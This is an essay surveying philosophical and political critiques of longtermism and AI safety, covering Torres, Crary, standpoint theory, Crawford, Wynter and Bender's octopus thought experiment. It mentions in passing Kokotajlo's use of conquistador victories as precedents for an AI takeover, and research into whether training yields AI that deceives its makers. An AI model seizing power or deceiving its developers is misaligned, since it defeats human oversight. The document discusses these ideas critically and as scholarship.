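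The first assumption comes from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being. On this view, creating a happy person is a gain, much as saving one is. Many people find this hard to believe. A couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong anyone, and few people would praise a government as much for raising the birth rate as for ending a famine. If only people now alive count, Bostrom's cut in risk protects about 8 billion people and saves 80 lives in expectation, less than a millionth of the figure that includes future people.

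Longtermism can be defended without that premise, though. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, points out that vast numbers of people will probably live after us whatever we do, and that when people are born does not change how much their well-being matters. Someone who sees no value in creating people could still put the far future first, for example by trying to prevent a tyranny that would last for thousands of years. Greaves and MacAskill also write in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that they do not assume consequentialism, the doctrine that the right act is whichever has the best results. In Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), Torres accepts that members of the wider effective altruism movement need not be utilitarians, but says utilitarianism has influenced the movement heavily.

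Sam Bankman-Fried showed where the assumption about gambles can lead. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would take it and keep taking it. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.2, but the chance that any Earth survives is about one in 840.

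Beckstead devotes two chapters to the difficulty. The simplest assumptions that support his thesis imply what he calls fanaticism, on which any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He argues that denying fanaticism contradicts other principles that seem obvious. He finds no consistent way out, and advises people to go on using the inconsistent principles "tastefully". In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an outline of the same project, he concedes that relaxing the assumptions significantly makes the far future matter much less and health in poor countries more pressing.

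Most longtermists answer that their practical case does not rely on tiny probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that there is a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next century, and that a billion dollars, carefully spent, would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. The billion would then cut the risk by one in 100,000, and each $100 of it by one in a trillion. The last number is so small only because $100 is a tiny share of a billion dollars, just as one vote is a tiny share of an election. This is a good answer to the charge of fanaticism, but the estimate of what a billion dollars would achieve is a guess. If the risk is anywhere near Ord's one in ten, concern for people now alive is reason enough to act.

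Thorstad disputes the factual assumptions behind the calculation. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives will exist only if humanity survives for ten million centuries, yet the people who quote the figure also believe that extinction is a serious danger this century. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity could expect to last about five more centuries, with five billion further lives at Bostrom's rate of a billion a century. Reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would then save 50 lives in expectation, not 100 million. Longtermists such as Ord reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will fall to almost nothing if humanity survives this period. They may be right, but the enormous totals depend on this prediction at least as much as on any moral premise.

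### From large sums to neglect and harm

Torres published the best-known attacks on longtermism in Current Affairs in July 2021 and in Aeon that October. Torres accuses longtermism of neglecting people and of harming them. These are different accusations and need separate answers.

Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) presents a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and helping one in every ten trillion of the 10²³ people who might live if humanity spread through our region of the universe. One in ten trillion comes to 10 billion people, so by longtermist reasoning one should help them and leave the billion in poverty. Torres thinks this reasoning gives the rich a "moral excuse" to neglect climate change. Jaan Tallinn, for example, told CNBC that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was runaway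 warming, and Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at one in 1,000, compared with one in ten for AI.

Torres cites Greaves and MacAskill's statement that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers", which was in the 2019 version of their paper but which they removed in 2021. Torres also cites their claim that $100 spent on making AI safe could be worth a trillion lives. The paper does give this figure, for a future of 10²⁴ people, along with estimates of a million and a hundred lives for smaller futures. Even a hundred lives would be several thousand times as many as $100 spent on malaria nets would save, so Torres chose the most startling number without misrepresenting the argument.

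Defenders reply that effective altruists do not spend money as though only the far future counted. Open Philanthropy has long divided its grants among several moral outlooks, a policy it calls worldview diversification. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 44% of the funding connected with effective altruism in 2019 went to global health and about 10% to risks from AI. That estimate predates the boom in AI and covers the whole movement, including donors who never accepted longtermism. But the FTX Future Fund, which Beckstead ran, supported only longtermist projects and committed about $160 million in 2022.

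The appeal to a diversified portfolio depends on the funder's doubt about longtermism, so a donor without doubts would have no such reason to keep buying malaria nets. Some longtermists offer a reply that does not depend on doubt. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a modest version of the view. This version does not imply that effects on the far future decide nearly every choice, or that they will continue to do so after society has invested heavily in the best projects. They leave open whether the more demanding version is true.

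In the Aeon essay *Against longtermism*, Torres warns that putting humanity's supposed potential above everything else could make terrible harm to living people more likely. Torres borrows an example from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who takes existential risk seriously. The CIA tells the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives, stopping him would save ten billion lives in expectation, far more than Germany's population of a little over 80 million. A president who accepted this calculation might order a nuclear attack on the whole country.

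Most longtermist authors rule this out by accepting side constraints, which limit what one may do to people even for a good result. Greaves and MacAskill separate the claim that some outcomes are better from the claim that people ought to bring them about, and they argue for the second only where no serious constraint applies. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it would bring about the best outcome, and that calculations which seem to justify harm are almost always mistaken. Ord tells readers of *The Precipice* not to be fanatical or act without integrity. In Current Affairs, Torres imagines two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that slightly raises the chance that 10¹⁴ future people will exist. Both buttons help somebody and neither kills anyone, so even a longtermist who values them equally has not agreed to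 sacrifice the million.

Torres concedes in the same essay that some longtermists had recently proposed constraints, but objects, correctly, that Bostrom has defended preemptive violence. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) writes that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides "whatever moral prohibition there normally is" against violating a country's sovereignty. His example is a state that refuses to control a technology with which somebody would sooner or later destroy the biosphere. He requires that persuasion fail first and that the force be no greater than necessary, and says the attackers may owe the country's people compensation. He also specifies that catastrophe would be highly probable without the attack, whereas the lunatic in Häggström's example has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. A government that cared only about its living citizens might well attack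 in Bostrom's case too.

Torres's remaining claim is a prediction that people who think the stakes are cosmic will find ways around the constraints they profess. The obvious example is Bankman-Fried, who had long said that he was making money in order to give it away, and whom a New York jury convicted in 2023 of defrauding his customers and lenders. But after FTX collapsed, he agreed with a Vox reporter that his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, so it is hard to know whether he stole for the sake of the future or for personal gain. One ambiguous case cannot confirm the prediction. Nor do the constraints that other longtermists endorse in their books refute it, since the prediction is that people will evade the constraints they endorse.

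### The disputed passages in context

Torres quotes heavily, and defenders often complain that the quotations lack context. The most notorious is Bostrom's remark that even the worst disasters of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres introduces it as a comment on the two world wars "(including the Holocaust)", the Black Death and other catastrophes. Bostrom's list includes both wars, the plague, car accidents and dangerous animals, but does not name the Holocaust. He was explaining that humanity learned to cope with such hazards by trial and error, but cannot do so with extinction. Earlier in the paper, he writes that calling a disaster "endurable" does not make it acceptable, and that a Nazi-style regime lasting ten years would be "extremely horrible".

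The context helps Bostrom less than his defenders suggest. Torres leaves out the next sentence, in which Bostrom adds that these catastrophes "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness". Bostrom did not need this claim to make his point about trial and error. The claim also covers AIDS, which was on his list and whose death toll was still rising when he wrote. Torres is wrong to suggest that Bostrom was indifferent to past atrocities, but right that Bostrom's way of adding up suffering and happiness makes them look small.

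The definition of existential disaster in Bostrom's 2002 paper supports Torres better than the "ripples" passage does. It includes cases where humanity survives but permanently loses the chance to become posthuman, so a peaceful world whose people had chosen to stay as they are could count as a catastrophe. Torres's description of the longtermist idea of "our potential" as a programme of conquering nature, settling space and replacing our species fits early Bostrom. It fits Ord less well, because he wants humanity to secure its safety first and then take a long time to decide what future would be best.

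Many readers find the Beckstead passage uglier. As Current Affairs quotes it, Beckstead found it plausible that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He was discussing ripple effects, the indirect consequences of an act that spread to other people and later generations. Workers in rich countries produce more and their economies innovate more, so he thought saving a life there might do more for the future. He had just applied the same reasoning to farm animals and concluded that relieving their suffering mattered less than he used to believe.

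Beckstead did not recommend moving aid from poor countries to rich ones. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, about 2,000 times what GiveWell estimates it costs to save a life with malaria nets. If those figures are even roughly comparable, a life in a rich country would need to matter about 2,000 times more before a donor should switch. Beckstead had helped start the first American branch of Giving What We Can and pledged half his income until retirement to fighting poverty in poor countries. He says at the start of the dissertation that "important" refers only to good and bad consequences, that he sets questions of justice aside and that he has no great confidence in his thesis.

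But a page before the passage, Beckstead writes that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach, or how good they are. That uncertainty leaves little support for ranking lives by the wealth of the country people live in. Torres adds that many poor countries are poor partly because richer ones colonised and exploited them, so the ranking would make an old injustice a reason to help its victims less. Beckstead could answer that he had set justice aside, but the injustice is why the passage offends people. The passage was also more than a student's speculation, since Beckstead later oversaw tens of millions of dollars in grants, though these went mostly to work on catastrophic risks and were not an attempt to save lives in rich countries first.

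### Crary, Srinivasan and the objection to tallying welfare

Crary would object to longtermism even if longtermists honoured every side constraint and gave half their money to the poor. In "Against 'Effective Altruism'", published in Radical Philosophy in 2021, she attacks the ideal of moral judgement behind their calculations. Effective altruists try to take what the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, favouring nobody and setting aside their attachments. Crary denies that one can see everything of moral importance from there. To recognise that a remark is a humiliation, for instance, one has to know who made it, to whom, and what has passed between such people before. A count of how much distress the remark caused leaves out most of this.

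Her argument draws on a long tradition in feminist philosophy. Since Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982), advocates of an ethics of care have argued that many obligations arise within particular relationships, such as those between parent and child or nurse and patient. An impartial tally of benefits can include those a mother provides, but it treats her as replaceable by anyone who would provide as much. Women have done most care work, usually for little or no pay, and feminist philosophers suspect that this is partly why moral philosophers overlooked it.

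The Oxford philosopher Amia Srinivasan focused on politics in her 2015 review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books. She complained that MacAskill did not address the deep sources of misery, including debt, war, exploited labour and the subordination of women. His method compares one additional donation or career with another, assuming the rest of the world stays the same. Srinivasan asked how anyone would use it to calculate the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary. Nobody has the probability of an unrecognisably different society, or a number for how good it would be, that the calculation would need. The method therefore favours projects that leave existing institutions alone, whatever the politics of the person using it.

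*The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), a volume of essays edited by Carol Adams, Crary and Lori Gruen, examines what happened when effective altruists brought this method to animal advocacy. Its contributors, many of whom work in the animal movement, report that money moved towards developing meat substitutes and towards campaigns with countable results, such as promises by food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Sanctuaries and local groups, including Black vegan organisers in American cities, had trouble showing how many animals they saved per dollar. The contributors who lost out have a stake in the argument, and caged hens do suffer. Still, the book documents a harm that the method misses because it does not count relationships between organisers and their neighbourhoods.

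Defenders have a reply to Srinivasan. The philosopher Jeff McMahan wrote that he is neither a community nor a state and can decide only what he will do. He may try to change institutions, he wrote, but has to ask whether he would help more people another way. Brian Berkey argued in 2018 that nothing in effective altruism favours private charity over politics, and that it requires people to pursue political change if that does more good. By then, Open Philanthropy had spent several years funding campaigns to reduce imprisonment in the United States.

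This reply addresses the charge that effective altruists have a principled bias against politics, but it does not address Crary's argument. She thinks people often need to take part in a struggle to see what is wrong and what would count as putting it right, so a neutral assessor who adds "political change" to the list of options may still misjudge it. Crary's view is harder to apply when money is short. A health minister who can afford either a dialysis unit or a vaccination campaign has to compare them somehow, and attending to particular relationships does little to help her. It may even lead her to favour the patients she happens to have met. Some counting seems unavoidable in her job, but Crary's useful point is that the minister should not rely on it alone.

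Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) argues that longtermists share the consequentialist core of effective altruism and tend to measure value in well-being, though they often say they are uncertain which moral theory is correct. But the familiar complaint that effective altruism's method ignores whatever nobody can measure applies much better to malaria nets than to longtermism, because nobody can run a trial on human extinction. Longtermists stopped relying on that kind of evidence years ago and now fund political work, including lobbying, treaty research and proposals to regulate companies.

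Crary's later essay therefore makes the more specific charge that longtermism turns attention away from present misery, leaves harmful social and economic structures unexamined, and owes its wealth to its "compatibility" with the arrangements that brought the world close to catastrophe. The charge has some force, since fortunes from Facebook, Skype and cryptocurrency paid for much of the movement. Longtermists who want a law against reckless AI development ask how to restrain the companies, but seldom ask why a few companies can endanger everyone. Yet they could ask that too, because if competition for profit makes catastrophe more likely, their own principles give them a strong reason to change it.

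### Disagreements about values and about conduct

Torres and the longtermists are closer on the moral standing of future people than the tone of the essays suggests. "You ought to care equally about people no matter when they exist," Torres writes in Current Affairs, and adds, "Care about the long term, I like to say, but don't be a longtermist." An essay in The Conversation that sides with Torres calls for more concern about what the world will be like in 1,000 years, when most of its ice may have melted. Climate policy has long rested on similar concern. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, discounted the welfare of future people by only 0.1% a year, to allow for the possibility that humanity would not survive. At that rate, a harm a century away counts about 90% as much as the same harm today, whereas at 3% a year it would count about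 5% as much.

Longtermists use this agreement to ask why concern should stop after a hundred years or so. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, note that climate policy often looks no further than the next century, although between 20% and 35% of the carbon dioxide emitted today may stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years. Torres does not object to counting the people who will live with that carbon dioxide. The moral disagreement is over three questions that more information about longtermists would not settle: whether it is a loss when possible people never come to exist, whether a small chance of an enormous good can outweigh a near-certain smaller one, and whether humanity has a "potential" that it would be wrong to leave unfulfilled.

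Torres's accusations about conduct can be checked against evidence. In Current Affairs, Torres reports that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects under pressure from longtermists. Simon Jenkins, an early effective altruist, said that after he criticised an idea in a Facebook group, somebody deleted his post within the hour and an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism phoned to tell him not to question the movement. Torres also quotes an employee of the centre who wanted members to show more appreciation of climate change, partly because neglecting it might alienate potential recruits. These individual accounts, some of them second-hand, justify suspicion of particular organisations, but they don't show that longtermism is false.

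Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to both essays in 2021. She argued that Torres often misrepresents longtermism and treats longtermists as more alike than they are, though she granted that the essays sometimes raise issues longtermists should discuss further. She is right that longtermists differ. Bostrom's early papers, Beckstead's guarded dissertation and MacAskill's popular book disagree about how confident to be and what one may do for the future, but Torres moves among them as if they shared one position. Torres responded in *A Harmful Idea* by reprinting Balwit's whole article with corrections inserted, and told readers at the start that she was defending her boss's views. Balwit's job is a reason to check her quotations against the originals, but it does not show that any of them are wrong, and Torres's quotations are worth checking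 too.

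## The claim that a narrow group's standpoint defines catastrophe

Crary's view that people may have to join a struggle to see what is wrong belongs to standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy. The same theory underlies the complaint that fear of extinction by AI reflects a "white male" perspective. The philosophers who developed the theory decades ago rejected the idea that a claim is worth less when a white man makes it. Many people who hear the complaint take it to mean this, however, and some who borrow from these philosophers come close to saying it.

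### What standpoint theorists assert

By the 1980s many feminists were tired of scientists who presented biased findings about women as neutral fact. Some were equally tired of colleagues who replied that all facts are social constructions. *Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988) rejected both positions. Haraway, a historian of science who trained as a biologist, called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". Every eye and camera picks up some things and misses others. Her dogs saw few colours but smelled far more than she did. Observers who admit where they stand can allow for their blind spots, and others can hold them to account for what they report. Haraway thought relativism was a god trick too, because someone who declares all views equal also refuses to take a particular standpoint.

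In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), the philosopher Sandra Harding explains how bias can survive good scientific practice. When laboratories repeat one another's experiments, they catch prejudices that only some researchers hold, because the results diverge, but they miss assumptions that every qualified researcher shares. The rules of method also apply too late, because they cover how a hypothesis is tested but not the decision that a problem was worth studying. Harding's remedy, which she calls "strong objectivity", requires researchers to examine themselves and their profession as critically as they examine their subject. She thinks they can do this properly only if they start from the lives of people the profession has pushed aside.

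Her reason for beginning there goes back to Hegel. To survive, a slave has to understand his master's life as well as his own, whereas the master can get by without understanding the slave. Marx and his followers applied the idea to factory workers, and feminist scholars extended it to women in the 1970s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* uses an example from Terri Elliot, in which one person walks up to a building and sees an entrance, while another arrives in a wheelchair and sees a flight of stairs with no ramp. They would agree on the number of steps, but probably only the wheelchair user would ask why the architect put them there.

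According to the encyclopedia, standpoint theorists make three main claims: that all knowledge is socially situated, that marginalised groups are better placed than others to notice certain things and ask certain questions, and that research, especially research on power, should begin with the lives of these groups.

Harding writes that marginal lives provide "the scientific problems and the research agendas—not the solutions", so a speaker's identity does not settle whether a claim is true. She points out that Hegel was not a slave and Marx was not a factory worker. She also compares the conflict between sexist and feminist claims to the conflict over whether the earth is flat, in which one side is wrong. Standpoint theorists distinguish a perspective, which everyone has, from a standpoint, which a group achieves through shared political struggle, not by birth. Haraway adds that the views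 of the oppressed are not "innocent" and need criticism like any others, and she warns academics against romanticising the powerless while claiming to see through their eyes.

In a well-known objection to standpoint theory, Helen Longino and Susan Hekman asked how anyone can call one standpoint better than another if nobody can judge from neutral ground. Kristina Rolin replied that people can use standards they already share, as long as anyone with a reason may challenge them. If she is right, whether a powerful AI system would escape control is still a question for ordinary evidence and argument, no matter who raised it.

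### What the machine knows, and on whose behalf

Alison Adam, a British scholar of computing, brought these ideas to AI in *Artificial Knowing* (1998). The leading AI systems of the time stored knowledge as facts and rules written by hand, and Adam examined two of them. The staff of Cyc, begun in 1984, were trying to write down the common sense that everybody has. Adam concluded that the knowledge they recorded belonged to people much like themselves, who were educated, professional Americans. Soar was meant as a general model of how people solve problems, but it drew on earlier experiments in which a small number of young men at an American university worked through puzzles in logic and arithmetic.

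Adam also noticed that neither system could hold bodily skills, such as how to soothe a baby or lift an invalid, because both represented knowledge as statements. Such skills are much of what people know, and societies have mostly left the work that uses them to women. Her criticism did not depend on the programmers' sex, since a woman typing facts into Cyc would have left out the same skills.

Engineers have since replaced handwritten facts with text from the web, but Adam's question still applies. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper pointed out that OpenAI had gathered the training text for GPT-2, one of its early models, by following links from the forum Reddit, where about two-thirds of American users were men.

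A claim that Cyc lacks some kind of knowledge is fairly easy to check. Later critics applied the same reasoning to what people in AI fear, where claims are harder to check.

### Crawford on the apex predator

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made the best-known version of the argument in a June 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She complained that warnings from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars while programmers were building racism and sexism into software already in use. A month earlier, the news organisation ProPublica had reported on a program that scored criminal defendants in Florida on their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people as high-risk about twice as often as white people.

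Crawford's explanation, at the end of the article, was that the loudest voices in the debate were "affluent white men", and that "perhaps for them" the greatest threat was an artificially intelligent "apex predator". She wrote that "the threats are here" for people who already faced marginalisation or bias.

Crawford's claim can be read in two ways. On the modest reading, people rank dangers partly by which ones they have met, so a man who has never been refused a loan or marked as a criminal by an algorithm is less likely to think of those dangers. Harding would agree. On the bolder reading, rich men fear a superintelligence because nothing else is left that could threaten them. That is a psychological theory about several thousand people, and Crawford's only evidence for it was a description of who was talking. She seems to have known this, since she qualified the claim with "perhaps".

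Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* restates the charge with less emphasis on race and sex. It argues that the story of a coming superintelligence owes little to scientific consensus and comes from "particular corridors of power", where its most vocal proponents are building the systems they warn against. This version is closer to standpoint theory's Marxist origins because it concerns what people do and own. It fits Sam Altman well, but it fits much less well for a doctoral student who has the same worry and lives on a small stipend.

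### White robots

In "The Whiteness of AI", Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2020) argue that humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock images of AI and AI characters in films nearly all look or sound white. They think this is partly because white people make most of the images, but also because Western audiences associate intelligence, professional competence and power with white people, and so imagine intelligent machines as white. In stories where these machines do the work of servants, people of colour can be missing from the future altogether.

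They warn that this imagery may misdirect concern about AI. Dihal told the University of Cambridge press office that white culture cannot imagine being conquered by superior beings who resemble the races it has called inferior, so it has to imagine the machine that takes over as white. Sax Rohmer's Fu Manchu novels, which began in 1913 and sold in the millions, are at least one large exception in popular fiction, since their villain is a Chinese genius who wants to rule the world.

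Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objects that AI is essentially automated mathematics and logic, and has nothing to do with race or colonialism. This misses the subject of the paper it criticizes, which is how people picture AI. Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, is more sympathetic but argues that whiteness needs to be studied together with gender and the job a machine is sold to do. A virtual assistant with a woman's voice and a male-looking killer robot may both seem white and still convey very different messages.

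Cave and Dihal answered in *Race and AI* that white characters and white-looking machines can play almost any role, while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones. In the film *Ex Machina* (2014), for example, the Asian-looking robot Kyoko is a mute servant, while the white-looking Ava outwits the men who test her.

The paper is good evidence about films and advertising, but it is less directly relevant to AI safety. The usual technical argument concerns a program that pursues the wrong goal, and it doesn't depend on the program looking human. Safety researchers have complained for years about newspapers that illustrate their work with pictures of the Terminator. Still, such images may influence which dangers the public and politicians find easy to believe.

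### Worlds that have already ended

In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) criticize popular writing on human extinction, global catastrophe and ecological collapse, and ask whose world the writers have in mind when they warn that it may end. They argue that these writers write in the name of humanity but mostly want to secure a future for white people. They recommend Black and Indigenous writing about the future as an alternative.

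Researchers at University College London estimated in 2019 that European colonisation killed about 55 million people in the Americas in the century after Columbus arrived, roughly 90% of the population. Whole languages, cities and religions disappeared. Under Bostrom's definition this was not an existential catastrophe, because humanity survived and kept its long-term prospects. The definition is consistent, and a word for the death of everyone is useful. But a reader whose ancestors were among the dead may reasonably ask why the field's most urgent term doesn't cover their deaths. *The End of the World, for Whom?*, a first-person essay from the climate justice movement, argues bitterly that modern civilisation stands on the "literal ashes" of others, and that alarm about a coming apocalypse reminds people from those broken worlds how thoroughly everyone else has forgotten them.

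Oppressed people, not only the powerful, have often talked about the end of the world. The Book of Revelation circulated among Christians who feared Roman persecution, and in 1890 the Lakota and other Plains peoples danced to bring about the end of the settlers' world and the return of their own dead. *Apocalypse from Below* places Mitchell and Chaudhury among green thinkers who believe apocalyptic thinking leads to authoritarian and discriminatory politics, and notes that other theorists have begun to defend such thinking.

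The history of conquest can even support the fear of AI. In a 2020 essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the victories of Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque as precedents for an AI takeover, because each man subdued large populations with a small force and a modest technical lead. Kokotajlo asked how so few people could win. Critics could use standpoint theory to also ask why the Tlaxcalans, who supplied most of Cortés's army, thought the alliance would benefit them, and when they learned otherwise. This seems a better use of the theory than deciding who is entitled to fear AI. Governments and companies that hand power to AI systems because a rival might do so first could learn from the answers.

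### Wynter's "Man" and the list of catastrophes

In a 2003 essay, Sylvia Wynter offered an account of how one group comes to speak for everybody. She argued that as European thinkers moved away from a Christian idea of the self, they began to define human beings by their reason. In her account, they defined reason by contrast with Black and Indigenous peoples, whom they treated as less than human, and used the contrast to justify slavery and conquest. Wynter calls the resulting figure "Man", a prosperous Western man whom people mistake for the human being in general. To people who make this mistake, which she calls "overrepresentation", a policy that protects Man appears to protect humanity.

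Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro apply this to AI safety in *Whose Safety?*, arguing that the field's boundaries determine "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". Their best evidence is the safety frameworks in which AI companies promise to act when a model becomes too dangerous. These frameworks focus on nearly the same dangers, namely help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and loss of control. Most have no threshold for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing, employment or the courts. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

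These critics conclude that severity does not determine which harms count as catastrophe and which count as bias. Severity can explain why a biological weapon and a biased hiring program are classed differently, since only the weapon could kill millions, but it explains the treatment of mass violence less well. In 2017 soldiers and mobs in Myanmar killed at least 6,700 Rohingya within a month, according to Médecins Sans Frontières, and drove more than 700,000 out of the country. Amnesty International concluded in 2022 that Facebook's ranking algorithms had amplified hatred of the Rohingya before the massacres. The killings meet the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people, yet the framework does not track AI that spreads ethnic hatred.

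There may be an innocent reason. OpenAI also requires that a danger be new and either sudden or impossible to repair, and incitement is an old danger that usually builds slowly. None of these criteria refers to anyone's identity, but somebody chose them, and people who had watched hatred build for years before a massacre might not have made suddenness a criterion. Harding meant this kind of choice when she wrote about assumptions that everyone in a group shares.

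AI safety also includes work outside companies' frameworks. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, uses a broader scheme that includes malfunctions and risks to society as a whole.

### Does the argument judge claims by their speakers?

Some of this criticism dismisses a claim because of who makes it. Even if a man fears superintelligence because he is rich and white, that is no reason to think superintelligence harmless, just as Galton's politics are no reason to reject statistical correlation. Standpoint theory doesn't support that inference, since Harding and Haraway both reject it. They do support suspicion about which questions people choose to ask, which is different from suspicion about the answers.

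The theory also has less to offer on some questions than on others. A slave learns about his master by living under him, but nobody has yet lived under a superintelligence. The Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI at less than $2 an hour know a good deal about how an AI company treats people it can easily replace, which is relevant to whether it will heed a warning. Neither they nor most safety researchers can tell from experience whether a training method will produce a system that deceives its makers, which is why the researchers run experiments.

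Critics of the argument also object that it treats groups as uniform. The rich white men of Silicon Valley disagree about human extinction. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Larry Page, the Google co-founder, has dismissed efforts to prevent it as "speciesist", and that the AI pioneer Richard Sutton has said humanity "should not resist succession" by machines. Page and Elon Musk are both white men and among the richest people in the world, but only Musk warns of extinction, so wealth, race and sex cannot explain the fear by themselves. Jacobin also reports that Sam Bowman, an AI professor who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, has done research to reveal and reduce algorithmic bias.

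The same is true of the people the critics want to hear from. Silva worked on *Whose Safety?* as a fellow of Black in AI Safety & Ethics, whose name covers both fields. Harding expected this, writing that women's lives conflict with one another and that there is no typical woman's life to start from.

The most common objection is that extinction would kill everyone. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Democracy Now! in 2023 that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". He is right about the outcome. If AI kills everyone, a poor woman in Lagos dies just as Tegmark does, and she has as much reason as he does to want it prevented.

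She may still have good reason to rank it lower. Ord's estimate of one in ten over a century comes to about 1% per decade, if the danger is spread evenly. Suppose one person has a 0.5% chance of dying from all other causes in the next ten years and another has a 5% chance, which is roughly the gap between thirty-year-olds in the richest and poorest countries. AI is then twice as dangerous as everything else combined for the first person, but only a fifth as dangerous for the second. Both could accept Ord's figure, reason correctly, and still disagree about what is most urgent. This is the best case for the modest reading of Crawford, and it doesn't depend on any theory about the psychology of white men.

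Tegmark's answer also leaves open which dangers short of extinction should count as catastrophes, and which ones go unstudied. People make these decisions with limited money and time, and a wider group might make them differently.

### Three predictions that evidence could refute

The standpoint charge is often too vague to test, but it implies at least three things that somebody could check.

One claim is that the people who work on AI safety come from a narrow range of backgrounds. A head count would show this, but judging its significance requires a comparison with other computer scientists. If safety researchers are about as white and as male as computer scientists in general, their race and sex cannot explain why they fear extinction and most of their colleagues do not. Sex and race may also be the wrong things to count, because Harding's worry about shared assumptions applies equally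 to people who went to the same few universities, read the same blogs and depend on the same funder.

If the bolder reading of Crawford's claim is right, affluent white men should worry about extinction more than other people who know equally much about AI. Earlier research on risk suggests the reverse. In an American survey published in 1994, James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz found that white men rated a wide range of hazards, including nuclear waste, as less dangerous than white women or people of colour did. If opinion about AI follows the same pattern, that would be strong evidence against the bolder reading. The modest reading could still be true, because it concerns which danger people put first, and someone can worry about extinction more than Musk does but worry even more about paying the rent.

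The remaining prediction is that safety research leaves out harm to other groups. Silva and Oduro tested it in a large sample of conference papers and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. That omission could reflect a division of labour, though. It would be stronger evidence if researchers overlooked harm caused by their own remedies. Developers often use filters to stop language models from producing abuse, and in 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that such filters were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. These filters are safety measures, and the people they silence are easy to identify. *Whose Safety?* reports that researchers who study this problem nevertheless publish their results as ethics rather than safety.

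AI ethics has faced the same charge. Abeba Birhane and colleagues read papers from the field's two leading conferences and argued in "The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics" (2022) that many discussed fairness in the abstract and paid only shallow attention to the people AI harms. They too drew on Wynter and, according to *Whose Safety?*, traced this habit to Western philosophers' preference for universal answers. Anyone who checks safety research for omissions should therefore check ethics research the same way. Counting the papers that name a group is only a start, since an author can name a community in a paper's abstract without asking anyone in it what they fear.

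## The claim that talk of extinction is hype

Tegmark's answer to the critics, that extinction would kill everyone, assumes that AI could cause extinction. Bender denies that anybody has built a machine capable of this or is about to. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she says that people who expect AI to kill us all and people who expect it to solve all our problems tell the same story, since both believe that all-powerful machines are inevitable and imminent. She calls this story a fantasy that helps convince customers that AI companies own a super-technology they should buy soon.

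Bender holds that language models do not understand what they produce, that companies exaggerate what the models can do, and that warnings of extinction serve as advertising. A reader can accept any of these claims and reject the others, and the events of 2026 have affected them very differently.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller set out the theory of language with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is brilliant at spotting patterns but knows no English and has never seen anything on either island. After listening for a long time, O can predict quite accurately how B will reply to each message. One day O cuts the cable and begins to answer in B's place.

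As long as A only wants company, O does well. When A reports that she has built a coconut catapult, O can tell her it is a great idea, because B often answered her news that way. Then a bear attacks. A writes that she has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O has never come across a stick or a bear and cannot connect the words to the things, so it cannot work out a plan to save her.

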